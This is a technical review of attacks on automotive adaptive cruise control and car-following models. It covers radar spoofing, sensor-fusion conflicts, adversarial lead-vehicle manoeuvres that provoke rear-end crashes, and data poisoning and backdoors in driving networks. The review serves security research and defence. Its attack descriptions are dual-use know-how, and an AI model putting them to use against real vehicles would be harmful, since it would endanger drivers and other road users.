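Radar measures distance directly, so a pattern on a truck has no effect on it. Most automotive radars transmit a frequency-modulated continuous wave, a signal whose frequency rises steadily in repeated sweeps called chirps. When an echo returns, the outgoing signal has already moved on to a higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies grows with the distance:

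distance = c · f / (2S)

Here f is the frequency difference, c is the speed of light and S is how fast the frequency rises. A radar signal takes 0.24 microseconds to reach an object 36 m away and return.

The radar obtains the speed by comparing successive chirps. If the lead vehicle gets slightly closer between two chirps, the second echo returns at a slightly different point in its wave cycle, called its phase:

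closing speed = λ · φ / (4π · T)

Here φ is the change in phase, λ is the wavelength and T is the time between chirps. Modern automotive radars use wavelengths of about 4 mm, so they can register tiny movements. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, the gap shrinks by only 0.15 mm in 50 microseconds, but the phase changes by about 28 degrees. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure for radio sensing in general, and also describes finding the direction by comparing the signals at several antennas.

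An ordinary radar cannot verify that a returning signal is a reflection of its own. A transmitter that controls the signal's timing and phase separately can therefore make the radar measure any combination of distance and speed. A transmitter in the car ahead also has an advantage in strength, because its signal crosses the gap once while a real echo crosses it twice.

An attack that shifts only the distance is easier to detect, because a modern radar also measures speed independently and the two values would contradict each other. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, point out this flaw in an earlier attack on a Lincoln MKZ test car. That attack imitated movement by shifting the distance from one moment to the next.

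### False echoes on real radar hardware

Komissarov and Wool built an attack that avoids the contradiction. They used one software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio whose signals are set by a computer, as the victim's radar and another as the attacker's. They simulated a lead vehicle 60 m ahead, travelling at the same speed as the victim.

In one test, the false signal imitated a vehicle braking at 10 m/s², so the measured distance fell from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds. In the other, it imitated a vehicle accelerating away at the same rate. The researchers repeated each test 15 times, and the distances and speeds agreed with each other and with how real cars move.

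This showed that the attack was possible in principle, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. The radios were connected by 15 m cables and worked at about 1 GHz instead of the 76 to 81 GHz of modern car radars, and the attacker knew the victim's settings.

Vennam, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *mmSpoof*, spoofed a radar without cables. Their device receives the radar's signal, alters it and sends it back, so it does not have to be synchronised with the radar. They tested it outdoors against a commercial 24 GHz radar at ranges of up to 100 m. In the tests with a moving car, the radar was on the car and the device stood on a tripod. The median error, relative to the distance and speed the attacker intended, was 1.8% for distance and 2.7% for speed.

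The moving-car test is better evidence that the device can control each value than that it can deceive convincingly. The device added a constant 30 m to the distance and a constant 2 m/s to the speed, which contradict each other because a false speed requires the distance error to change over time. Vennam and colleagues did produce changing distances and speeds together when the device and radar were a fixed distance apart.

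*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) added the ability to hide a real vehicle. A radar registers an object only where the echo stands out from the background, so an attacker can hide a vehicle by raising the background around its position. *MadRadar* can also hide a real vehicle and create a false one elsewhere, so that the vehicle seems to move. Before attacking, it estimates the settings of the victim's radar from the radar's transmissions.

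In a test with two moving cars, the attacker's car drove away at 13 m/s from a victim travelling at 4.5 m/s, but the victim's radar showed a vehicle approaching at about 12 m/s. In a separate test, with the attacker and victim parked, the radar lost a real car that was driving away about 50 m from it.

Hunt and colleagues also used a research radio as the victim's radar, at about 1.5 GHz. Nine out of ten false objects were within 9.7 m of the intended distance and 1.8 m/s of the intended speed. In a simulation of a full automotive radar, nine out of ten were within 1.09 m and 0.12 m/s. They attribute the larger errors with the radio to hardware limits, and estimate that equipment for the frequency band real automotive radars use would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

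Duke University's announcement, *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* (Kingery, 2024), describes the demonstrations more dramatically, as using real-world radar systems in cars moving at roadway speeds. The cars were real, but they drove at 47 and 16 km/h, and the victim's radar was not a production sensor.

In *mmSpoof* and *MadRadar*, the false object appears in the direction of the attacker, so the attacker has to be in front of the follower to create a false lead vehicle. Xiao, Zhou and Yan (2025) try to remove this restriction in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*. They placed false objects at chosen distances and angles, with average errors of 0.45 m and 2.67 degrees. At 36 m, the angular error moves the object 1.7 m to the side, so a false vehicle aimed at the middle of a lane would usually stay in that lane. They tested the method only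 in a radar simulator.

Distance also limits these attacks. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, reports that false signals weaken as they travel and that hiding an object requires a strong signal. A following car is an unusually good target in this respect because it stays close behind the same vehicle.

The published defences mostly vary the radar's signal at random, so an attacker cannot prepare a matching echo. This would hinder Komissarov and Wool's attack, but a device that sends back the radar's own signal also sends back its random variations. Vennam and colleagues expect the defence to work against their own attack only if the radar changes its settings faster than the device can estimate them, which would make the radar considerably more complex.

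When Hunt and colleagues randomised the victim's timing, the false objects became much less accurate. A broader interference signal could still hide a real car, but this resembles jamming and should be easier for the victim to notice.

### Does a second sensor help?

Most cars with ACC can compare radar with camera data. Sensor fusion, which combines the readings into one estimate, is an obvious defence against an attacker who can interfere with only one sensor. How well it works depends on what each sensor contributes and what the software does when their readings conflict.

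*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* provides the most direct test for car following, adding a simulated radar to OpenPilot in CARLA. Without an attack, the camera and radar usually agreed, and the merged distance had a typical error of 0.81 m once the follower was fairly close. Under the camera attack, the radar reduced the error in the merged distance, but the car still crashed.

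OpenPilot's design partly explains why radar may not be enough. According to Guo and colleagues, radar measures distance and speed very accurately but cannot tell whether an object is a vehicle to follow, so OpenPilot leaves that decision to the camera. If the network's confidence in a lead vehicle falls below 0.5, the system treats the lead vehicle as invalid, even when the radar echo is clear.

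In Ma and colleagues' attack on forward collision warning, correct radar data did not prevent the delayed red light either.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more widely, using recorded drives and two object detectors and three depth estimators that merge camera and radar data inside a neural network. Each test corrupted one sensor's data and left the other's intact. The camera corruptions were ordinary blur, several kinds of motion blur, and the distortion caused by an extra lens in front of the camera.

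Corrupting the camera data substantially worsened both detection and depth estimation, even at moderate strength. Corrupting the radar data had smaller effects, especially on detection. According to Zhou and colleagues, this is because the networks rely heavily on detailed camera features, but filter the sparse radar data and weight it by confidence.

As in the OpenPilot experiment, a correct radar did not make up for a bad camera. But Zhou and colleagues used general corruptions, did not choose them to produce a particular false distance, and scored the networks on all objects in the scene. A targeted attack on the lead vehicle could therefore do more damage than they measured. Corrupted radar had a limited effect in their tests, but a consistent false echo like *MadRadar*'s could still mislead the networks.

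Hunt and colleagues did not test their attack against sensor fusion and acknowledge that other sensors might defeat it. Miroslav Pajic, who co-led the project at Duke, gave Kingery the example of a cruise control that speeds up at night because its radar wrongly shows the car ahead pulling away. By the time the cameras reveal the mistake, he argues, the driver could already be in trouble. Komissarov and Wool add that radar may be the only reliable sensor in bad weather, so a car that relies on it more in fog is also easier to deceive then.

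When the sensors disagree, the software needs a rule, and an attacker can exploit every simple one. Suppose the radar correctly measures 36 m but an altered image makes the camera report 70 m. Averaging them gives 53 m, which at 30 m/s looks like a comfortable headway of 1.8 seconds. Using the shorter distance gives the right answer here, but a false radar echo 10 m ahead would then make the car brake on an empty road. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking prevents that, but lets an attacker hide a real vehicle by fooling either one.

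Zhou and colleagues recommend that the network estimate how reliable each sensor is at each moment, check the sensors against each other and adjust their weights accordingly. They base these proposals on their measurements but have not yet tested them. Additional hardware might be a simpler check in some cases. Vennam and colleagues note that their 24 GHz device would not affect a second radar at 77 GHz, so a false vehicle would appear on only one of the two. They also expect high-resolution imaging radars to detect that a false echo lacks the shape of a car, although the attack could still degrade the system's performance.

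## Can another car's driving be the attack?

A driver can attack the car behind without tampering with its sensors, messages or software. The attacker drives in a way that leads the follower's model into a situation it handles badly, then brakes. The follower still measures the gap and both speeds correctly, so comparing one sensor with another does not help. The attacker needs a car, a place in front of the target and a way to find out which manoeuvres the target's model handles badly.

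Most of the evidence on neural car-following models comes from one team at the University of Surrey, working in simulation.

### A lead vehicle trained to be hit

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) simulated two cars on a straight highway. One of two neural networks from the team's earlier work drove the following car. The first had learned by imitating the built-in driver of a commercial simulator, and the second by reinforcement learning. Both had a target headway of 2 seconds.

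A third network, the adversary, drove the lead vehicle. Every 40 milliseconds it received the follower's speed and acceleration, the relative speed and the headway, and chose its own acceleration. This was a black-box attack. The adversary's reward at each step was

reward = min(1/headway, 100)

The adversary's reward at each step is 0.5 for a headway of 2 seconds and 1 for a headway of 1 second. It is capped at 100, which applies below 0.01 seconds, practically at contact. Training discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so holding the follower at 2 seconds forever gives a total reward of about 50, while a single step at the cap gives 100. The adversary therefore gains from a crash even though the crash ends the drive.

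Kuutti and colleagues limited the lead vehicle's acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s² and kept its speed within a highway range so that it would drive plausibly. Other researchers had earlier built an adversary without such limits. It approached its target from behind at high speed, which reveals little about the target's weaknesses.

The team tested four speed ranges against each follower, with five training runs of 2,500 drives for each combination. Each drive lasted five minutes or until a collision. The 100,000 drives produced 11,243 collisions, 11,227 with the imitation learner and 16 with the reinforcement learner. The table shows the average number of collisions per run of 2,500 drives.

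| Lead vehicle's speed | Imitation learner | Reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Both followers had trained with lead vehicles in the first range. The imitation learner crashed often even in that range, and more often when the lead vehicle could slow down further. The counts include the adversary's early, less effective attempts, so it probably succeeded at a higher rate once fully trained.

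Both followers had earlier driven for 10 hours without a collision behind a lead vehicle with preset manoeuvres, including emergency braking. Those 10 hours amount to only 120 five-minute drives, and the adversary needed an average of 245 to 1,031 drives to cause its first crash with the imitation learner. A much longer ordinary test might also have found some crashes.

More worryingly, the ordinary test ranked the two followers in the wrong order. The imitation learner looked safer because its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, while the reinforcement learner's fell to 1.11 seconds. The experiment does not show that reinforcement learning is safer in general, because it compared only one network of each kind. The reinforcement learner also had a recurrent layer and its own acceleration as an input, and the imitation learner had neither.

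### Why the follower kept accelerating

The imitation learner accelerated whenever its headway exceeded 2 seconds, even if the lead vehicle was braking and already much slower. The adversary exploited this by pulling away, waiting until the follower accelerated hard to catch up, and then braking at its limit. In some training runs the adversary sped up and slowed down repeatedly until the follower came close enough. In others it first slowed both cars to a low speed and then pulled away.

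Suppose the lead vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, and the follower is 70 m behind at 24 m/s, a headway of 2.9 seconds, and accelerating at 2 m/s². The lead vehicle then brakes at 6 m/s². After 0.75 seconds the follower is the faster car, but its headway is still 2.8 seconds, so it keeps accelerating. The headway takes 2.6 seconds from the start of braking to fall to 2 seconds. By then the gap is 59 m, the closing speed is almost 15 m/s and the time to collision is 4 seconds.

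If the lead vehicle slows to 12 m/s and stays there, the follower can still avoid a crash by immediately braking at 2.5 m/s². It would have needed only about 1 m/s² if it had started braking when it became the faster car. The delay therefore uses up much of the safety margin, especially on a slippery road, and braking too weakly after the delay leads to a crash.

The imitation learner received the relative speed as an input, but its teacher always stayed near a 2-second headway, so the recordings contained few examples of a large gap closing fast. The adversary exploits this weakness of behavioural cloning, described earlier, by deliberately putting the follower in these rare situations. The Intelligent Driver Model is less exposed to this attack because a higher closing speed increases its desired gap at any distance.

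### Retraining against hostile lead vehicles

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, retrained the imitation learner against such adversaries. ARC stands for Adversarially Robust Control. It follows the same min-max idea as adversarial training, except that the attacker changes its driving instead of the model's inputs. The adversary learns to reduce its own training loss, and the follower learns to increase that same loss:

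follower's loss = −(adversary's loss) + λ · |new action − original network's action|

The last term penalises the follower for departing from the original network's behaviour, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, a follower trained against one fixed adversary never crashed, but it learned to stay an average of 585 m behind, a headway of 21 seconds. That is too far back for useful car-following.

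With the penalty, the results depended heavily on the number and kind of adversaries used in training. The team trained five new adversaries against each finished follower and recorded the average number of collisions per 2,500 drives. The original network averaged 800. A follower retrained against a single fixed adversary averaged 2,490 and also crashed 55 times in ordinary driving. When the single adversary could keep learning during training, the follower drove normally in ordinary tests but still averaged 1,150 collisions against new adversaries. This follower had apparently learned to counter one opponent and become easier for others to exploit.

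Training against several adversaries in parallel, each learning separately, worked better. Collisions fell to 456 with five adversaries, 224 with ten and 78 with 25, but rose to 320 with 50. Kuutti and colleagues attribute the rise to the fixed total of 2,500 training drives, which left too little experience with each adversary.

The best version cut collisions by 90% with almost no loss of performance in ordinary driving. Its average headway stayed at 1.99 seconds and its shortest at 1.74 seconds, while its smallest gap fell from 23.8 m to 23.6 m. But about 3% of the drives with new adversaries ended in a crash, and an adversary trained on more than 2,500 drives would probably have found more weaknesses.

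### Learning from recorded crashes

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden also used crashes as training data in *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* (2021). They trained a network to output two probability distributions over the pedal position, one for safe actions and one for unsafe actions. The network learned the safe distribution from two hours of driving by the simulator's built-in driver, and the unsafe one from the last second before each of more than 11,000 crashes caused by adversaries.

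The crash recordings do not show what the follower should have done. The training therefore pushes the safe distribution away from the unsafe one in those situations:

total loss = error on safe driving + error on crashes − difference between the two distributions

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. On the road, the network uses the average of the safe distribution.

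New adversaries trained against this network caused no collisions, compared with 800 for the original network. When the lead vehicle braked hard, the new network braked too, even when its headway was above 2 seconds. In one example, it stayed at least 1.48 seconds behind an adversary that made the original network crash.

However, the new network performed worse in normal driving. Its average headway barely changed, at 1.95 seconds, but its shortest headway fell from 1.74 to 1.13 seconds and its smallest gap from 23.8 to 11.3 m. It sometimes braked just as the lead vehicle began to speed up, then accelerated hard to catch up. Kuutti and colleagues call this a comfort problem, but unexpected braking can also endanger the car behind.

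| Follower | Collisions with new adversaries, per 2,500 drives | Collisions in ordinary tests | Average headway | Shortest headway in ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation learner | 800 | 0 | 1.99 s | 1.74 s |
| ARC, one adversary that keeps learning | 1,150 | 0 | 2.02 s | 1.55 s |
| ARC, 25 adversaries | 78 | 0 | 1.99 s | 1.74 s |
| Mixture density network, safe driving only | 63 | 1 | 1.90 s | 0 s (crash) |
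| Adversarial Mixture Density Network | 0 | 0 | 1.95 s | 1.13 s |

The fourth row suggests that most of the improvement did not come from the crash data. The network in that row, like the original, learned only from the built-in driver, but it output a distribution instead of a single action, and its collisions with adversaries fell from 800 to 63. It also crashed once in ordinary driving. The crash data may have been necessary to remove the remaining collisions.

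The zero also applies only to a narrow range of adversaries. The test adversaries were new, but they had the same reward and acceleration limit as the ones that generated the crash data, and they drove at 12 to 30 m/s.

*Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) replaces the learned adversary with a search tool. The tool looks for a starting position, speed and series of accelerations for the lead vehicle that make the follower crash or drive backwards, and training then continues on the cases it finds. The paper applies this method to a learned ACC policy and a learned braking assistant.

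In 28,037 test scenarios with lead vehicles taken from motorway recordings, the ACC policy crashed in 0.24% after ordinary training, 0.17% after training against a learned adversary and none after training with the search tool. For the braking assistant, the rates were 4.59%, 2.70% and 0.015%. These tests measure safety behind ordinary drivers, so they do not show whether a new attacker could still cause crashes. The braking assistant's reward penalised only crashing and reversing, so training did not discourage it from falling far behind.

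### Hostile manoeuvres against rule-based cruise control

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar attack works against cruise control without a neural network. In its CARLA simulation of four cars in a line, the attacker drives in front and tries to make the cars behind hit each other without being hit itself.

The three followers used a simple rule-based ACC that tries to keep a fixed gap. If the gap is even slightly larger than desired, the controller switches to ordinary cruise control and accelerates toward the set speed, regardless of the lead vehicle's speed. This resembles the imitation learner's flaw, except that here a designer wrote it into the rule.

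Earlier versions of the attack used fixed patterns of braking and acceleration. In *D4+*, the attacker can set the throttle or brake to any level at regular intervals, with smooth transitions between them. *D4+* uses two search methods to find the settings. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier simulations to predict which settings to try next, found 1,840 successful attacks on traffic at a steady speed and 1,594 on cars starting from rest. The cross-entropy method found 869 and 369, respectively.

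The most common successful manoeuvres resembled those of Kuutti and colleagues' adversary. The attacker pulled away to open a gap, the followers accelerated to close it, and the attacker braked hard. If nobody crashed, the attacker tried again. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues call this pattern emergent because nobody had programmed it. In earlier tests with fixed patterns, the cars that crashed differed in speed by an average of 6 to 9 km/h, and by 25 km/h in the worst case.

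The attack worked best when the followers kept a gap of 7 to 9 m. At much shorter gaps, the attacker tended to be hit as well. With one of the fixed patterns and a gap of 2 m, the first follower hit the attacker in every run. Larger gaps gave the followers more time, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues recommend at least 11 m.

That advice is too weak for a real motorway. A gap of 11 m is a headway of 0.55 seconds at 20 m/s and 0.37 seconds at 30 m/s. They tested gaps of 3 to 15 m at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s, which are all headways of 0.75 seconds or less. The following cars in Kuutti and colleagues' experiment aimed for a headway of 2 seconds, so the crash counts from the two experiments are not comparable.

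*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trained surrounding vehicles to make a learned driving policy fail, then trained a more robust policy against them. It measured the damage as lost reward, which is a poor measure of how often the attacked car would hit the car in front.

### Would any follower have crashed?

An attacker with enough freedom can make any car crash, for instance by cutting in 2 m ahead and stopping dead. A collision therefore reveals a flaw in the follower only if a reasonable driver could have avoided it. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review, describes a method that skips this check and counts every collision as a failure, including some that were a pedestrian's fault. Other methods search for avoidable collisions.

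Kuutti and colleagues argue that the limits on their lead vehicle's speed and acceleration make every collision preventable, but they did not replay the crashes with a careful driver in the following car. A rough calculation supports their claim. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s with a 2-second headway, and the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² down to 12 m/s. A follower that reacts after one second can avoid a collision by braking at about 2.3 m/s², and tyres allow about 3.9 m/s² on the slipperiest simulated road, which has a friction coefficient of 0.4.

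Neither the reinforcement learner nor the Adversarial Mixture Density Network had a collision when the lead vehicle stayed at or below 30 m/s. Each follower faced adversaries trained specifically against it, so the lead vehicles' manoeuvres differed between tests. Still, the results show that a follower can keep a normal average headway and avoid collisions with adversaries under these limits, so the imitation learner's crashes look like failures of that model.

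Crashes at very short headways are harder to judge, because at equal speeds the headway limits how long a follower can wait before braking. Wang, Nair and Althoff allowed for this limit when they made sure that each of their scenarios was solvable. The lead vehicle had to start at least this far ahead:

safe distance = (v² − u²)/(2 · 10) + 0.3 · v

As in OpenPilot's safe gap, v and u are the speeds of the follower and the lead vehicle. The formula assumes braking at 10 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the distance is 9 m. An automated system with excellent brakes on a dry road might follow safely at that distance, but a human driver could not. In the *D4+* simulations, cars with a gap of 3 m at 30 m/s had 0.1 seconds to react. The mistake was following so closely, and better braking decisions could hardly have made up for it.

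Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, test more systematically whether the system under test is responsible for a collision. They record the attacker's motion in a collision, then replay it with a model of a careful and competent driver in place of the system. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute the collision to the system.

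In simulations based on urban driving, the reference driver could have avoided only 7.3% of the collisions produced by an earlier attack generator, STRIVE, and 44.8% of those produced by another, SafeSim. For Xiao and colleagues' own generator, CARS, the figure was 88.7%. With two other reference models, it was 79.7% and 97.1%, and all three models avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases. On motorway data from China, the main reference model avoided 76.4% of the CARS collisions.

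The tested driving planners also steer, so these percentages do not apply to car-following models. The method should still suit car following well, because its reference drivers respond only by braking. However, the attacker's motion stays fixed in the replay, while a real attacker could change tactics against the careful driver and might still cause a crash.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's input. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. At 60 km/h that distance is 26.7 m for a passenger car, a headway of 1.6 seconds.

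The braking rule applies even when the lead driver brakes out of malice, so a car approved under it that crashed as the imitation learner did would have failed the requirement. The regulation does not apply to ordinary ACC, where the human driver remains responsible for keeping a safe distance.

A court would probably hold a driver who braked to cause a crash at least partly responsible, if somebody could prove the intent. Proving this would be especially difficult after an attack like the one in *D4+*, because the attacker's car is never hit and can drive away.

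## Can the training data be corrupted?

An attacker can also attack a model before it is installed in a car, by poisoning its training data. Some poisoning makes the model worse in general. A backdoor instead leaves the model working normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For a rear-end risk model, that output might be the class "safe". For a model that outputs a number, it might be an acceleration of 2 m/s² or a gap of 80 m.

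Backdoors are probably a greater danger than general damage to the model, because developers test a model before they use it and, according to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a visibly damaged one is unlikely to reach production. Gupta and Passerone point out that general damage also requires access to more of the data, while a few well-chosen samples can be enough for a targeted attack.

Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, describe such attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. They also apply the word "poisoning" to false data that reach a finished model. The strategy is usually a problem with two levels:

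choose changed data D′ to maximise harm(θ′)

where θ′ are the parameters that minimise the training error on D′

To find the most effective change to the training data, attackers would have to retrain the model for every candidate, so they use approximations. Wang and colleagues rate the risk of poisoning as impact times likelihood, much like the ISO/SAE 21434 method, but they know of only one study that has assessed it this way in transport.

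### A label that two metres can flip

Suppose the labels in a dataset call any headway below 1.0 second "risky", and an attacker adds 2 m to the stored gaps.

| Speed | True gap | True headway | Headway after adding 2 m | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 28.5 m | 0.95 s | 1.02 s | Yes, to "safe" |
| 30 m/s | 20 m | 0.67 s | 0.73 s | No |
| 15 m/s | 13.5 m | 0.90 s | 1.03 s | Yes, to "safe" |

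At 30 m/s, the change flips the label of every record with a true gap of 28 to 30 m. The network learns something false only if its input and label disagree. If it receives the same altered gap, it learns that 30.5 m at 30 m/s is safe, which is correct under the rule. The input and label can disagree if the input is video, or if the model predicts a later risk class, like the SHRP2 model that uses two seconds of data to predict the next two. In the second case, the attacker could alter only the later gaps.

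A network trained on these flipped labels would warn slightly late, at a headway of 0.93 seconds at 30 m/s and 0.87 seconds at 15 m/s. The easiest labels to flip are therefore those where an error matters least. To teach the network that a 15 m gap at 30 m/s is safe, the attacker would have to add 15 m to the gap or rewrite the label directly.

A defender can find rewritten labels by recomputing them from the stored gap and speed. False gaps are harder to find. A 2 m jump between two readings 0.1 seconds apart implies an extra 20 m/s of relative speed, which a physical plausibility check would catch. But a constant 2 m offset throughout a recording would pass that check because every change in the gap is still correct. The offset could also be mistaken for a difference in how the gap was measured, since measuring from front bumper to front bumper adds more than 4 m. Only a second measurement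 of the same gap would show whether the recorded one is correct.

The direction of the harm is reversed for a car-following model that imitates drivers. If the stored gaps are 2 m too long, the model learns to follow at a greater distance than drivers really keep. The attacker would have to shorten the gaps to make it tailgate.

### Who can reach the data

Many researchers train on the same few public recordings, so an altered copy could affect a lot of models. An attacker can also corrupt the data a carmaker collects from its customers' cars by changing the scene that those cars record.

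*Bait and Switch* (2020) describes an attack on the training data of a system that keeps learning while in use. The attacker put up billboards near traffic lights where cars were collecting data, and the network learned to rely on them. Its accuracy fell to 84% with 3 traffic lights involved in the attack and to 35% with 37. The picture on the billboard did not matter, and the attack still worked after the billboards moved by a few metres.

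Data provenance, a signed record of where each file came from and who changed it, should expose an altered copy of a public dataset. It would not help against the billboards, because the recordings are genuine and the labels are correct.

### False labels from a fleet

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the new parameters to a server, which averages them. This protects privacy but prevents the server from checking the cars' labels.

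Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, tested the effects of corrupted training data on networks that classify the road surface. This matters for rear-end risk because a car needs a longer gap on a slippery road. They used real road images and a simulated fleet of 40 cars, 12 of them malicious, from which the server picked eight at random in each of 60 training rounds. In the friction test, the malicious cars relabelled water-covered roads as dry.

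The attack reduced overall accuracy by only about 4 percentage points on average, but it cut the share of water-covered roads that the networks recognised by about 24 points. The table shows that share, in percent, for three networks and several ways of combining the cars' parameters.

| Method | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B1 | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 76.7 | 80.2 | 82.9 |
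| Averaging | 50.8 | 60.1 | 58.0 |
| Krum (keeps a single car's model) | 40.0 | 41.9 | 45.8 |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 50.6 | 68.8 | 48.7 |
| Median | 44.5 | 69.5 | 62.3 |
| FLARE | 56.6 | 74.3 | 62.1 |

FLARE is Liu and Papadimitratos's own defence. Honest and malicious cars disagree mainly about two classes, here "water" and "dry", so the parameters that feed those two outputs change the most. FLARE finds the two outputs whose parameters changed most, groups the cars by their changes to those parameters and leaves out the outliers. It blacklists cars that are outliers too often. Because every car has a certificate, the server can also report these cars and have their access revoked.

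FLARE was the best or nearly the best method for each network, but the results were still 6 to 21 points below those without an attack. If the server picks 8 of 40 cars at random and 12 of the 40 are malicious, at least half of the selected cars are malicious in about one round in six. Any method that treats the minority as suspect can then remove the wrong cars. Liu and Papadimitratos leave attackers who cooperate and adapt to the defence for later work. *FedTrident* (2026) compares FLARE with a newer defence, DEFEND, on the same task.

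Ordinary accuracy counts every mistake equally, so they also propose a score that gives larger mistakes more weight. They order the classes by danger and multiply each mistake by (e/2) to the power of the number of steps between the true class and the predicted one. A mistake of two steps has a weight of 1.85. The same weighting would suit a rear-end risk model with several levels of risk.

### Flipping the labels of an intrusion detector

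An intrusion detector classifies vehicle data as normal or malicious, so it might catch a false gap reading before the car acts on it. An attacker can try to evade the detector during a drive, or weaken it beforehand by flipping labels in its training data.

Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli (2025), in *LFD-IDS*, tested label flipping on a small neural network that detects attacks. The data were tyre pressures, tyre temperatures and GPS positions from real vehicles, with unrealistic values inserted to represent attacks. The detector's accuracy was 99.96% with correct labels, 67.26% with 30% of the labels flipped, and 51.09% with 50% flipped.

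These figures may overstate the damage. Even a perfect detector would score only 70% and 50% if tested against labels of which 30% and 50% were wrong. The paper reports the same 67.26% and 51.09% for the last round of training, where accuracy was presumably measured against the flipped labels. The attack also assumes a lot of access. Pooranian and colleagues let each attacker change only one vehicle's data, so flipping 30% of the labels would require control of roughly 30% of the fleet's data.

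The defence sorts the training data into two clusters, relabels samples near a cluster's centre with the cluster's label, and retrains the network. This restored accuracy to above 99.85%. It works well here because the inserted values lie far from the normal ones. Clustering would probably not repair labels set by a headway threshold, because headways of 0.95 and 1.02 seconds have different labels but are nearly equal.

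### A manoeuvre as a trigger

Another car's movement can trigger a backdoor in a driving model, with no visible mark needed. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) demonstrated this on networks that predict where nearby vehicles will go. When the vehicle closest to the automated car makes a rare but physically possible movement, the poisoned network predicts a false path for that vehicle, such as a turn toward the automated car.

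The attack first searches for a trigger, a small change to the vehicle's past path that misleads a substitute for the victim's network. A training sample that paired the trigger with a false future path would look wrong, because the vehicle would seem to leave its lane. The attack therefore bends the lanes in selected samples, along with the traffic on them, so that the false path looks like ordinary lane keeping. It chooses the bends so that training on these samples shifts the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the trigger would. The attacker needs the training data but no knowledge of the victim's network.

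Altering 5% of the training samples raised the average error of a network called HiVT on ordinary recordings only from 0.66 to 0.75 m, but with the trigger present the error was 3.67 m. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues count an attack as successful if it adds more than 1 m to the error of a network trained on unaltered data. By that measure, 74 to 91% of attacks succeeded across six networks and two sets of recorded driving. Some attacks would have been easy to notice, since one network's error on ordinary recordings more than doubled, from 0.95 to 2.09 m.

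The attack still worked when the attacker had access to only half of the training data, with a success rate of 86% for HiVT. However, the paper reports identical success rates for adding more attacking vehicles and for poisoning more samples, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested only one defence, which limits unusually strong parameter updates during training and adds noise to them. It reduced the attack's success rate only from 91% to 89% for HiVT and from 79% to 74% for another network. A physics check would not help much either, because the attack keeps the paths physically possible. Comparing the stored lanes with an independent map of the same road might expose the bends, but the team did not test this.

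They also did not connect the predictors to a moving car. To cause a rear-end collision, the backdoor would have to make the network predict that a braking lead vehicle will keep its speed, which is a different error from a false turn.

Chen et al. (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, attacked models closer to control of the car. They planted backdoors in five driving agents trained by reinforcement learning on recorded driving instead of trial and error. The trigger is a combination of movements by several other vehicles. To prevent accidental activation, the training also included similar movements that should have no effect. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) explores backdoors in traffic-congestion controllers that use reinforcement learning. Unlike the hostile lead vehicles in the Surrey simulations, a driver who knew such a trigger would not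 have to search for the model's weaknesses.

### Backdoors in models that output a number

The usual way to look for a backdoor in a classifier is to treat each class in turn as the attacker's possible target and search for a small change that pushes every input into that class. This does not work for a network that estimates distance, because it has no finite list of possible outputs to check.

Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, studied a backdoor attack on a network that prices financial derivatives. The network takes only five numbers as input, so it is similar in form to a car-following model. They found that the attack succeeds only if correctly labelled training samples surround the mislabelled ones. An attacker targeting a car-following model would therefore falsify the accelerations in the training data only within a small range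 of gaps and speeds.

The defence searches for points near the training data where the network's error is greatest, using a slow but trusted calculation as the reference. For a headway label, that calculation is a simple division. A driver's acceleration has no comparable reference, because drivers respond differently to the same situation. The Intelligent Driver Model could provide only a rough check.

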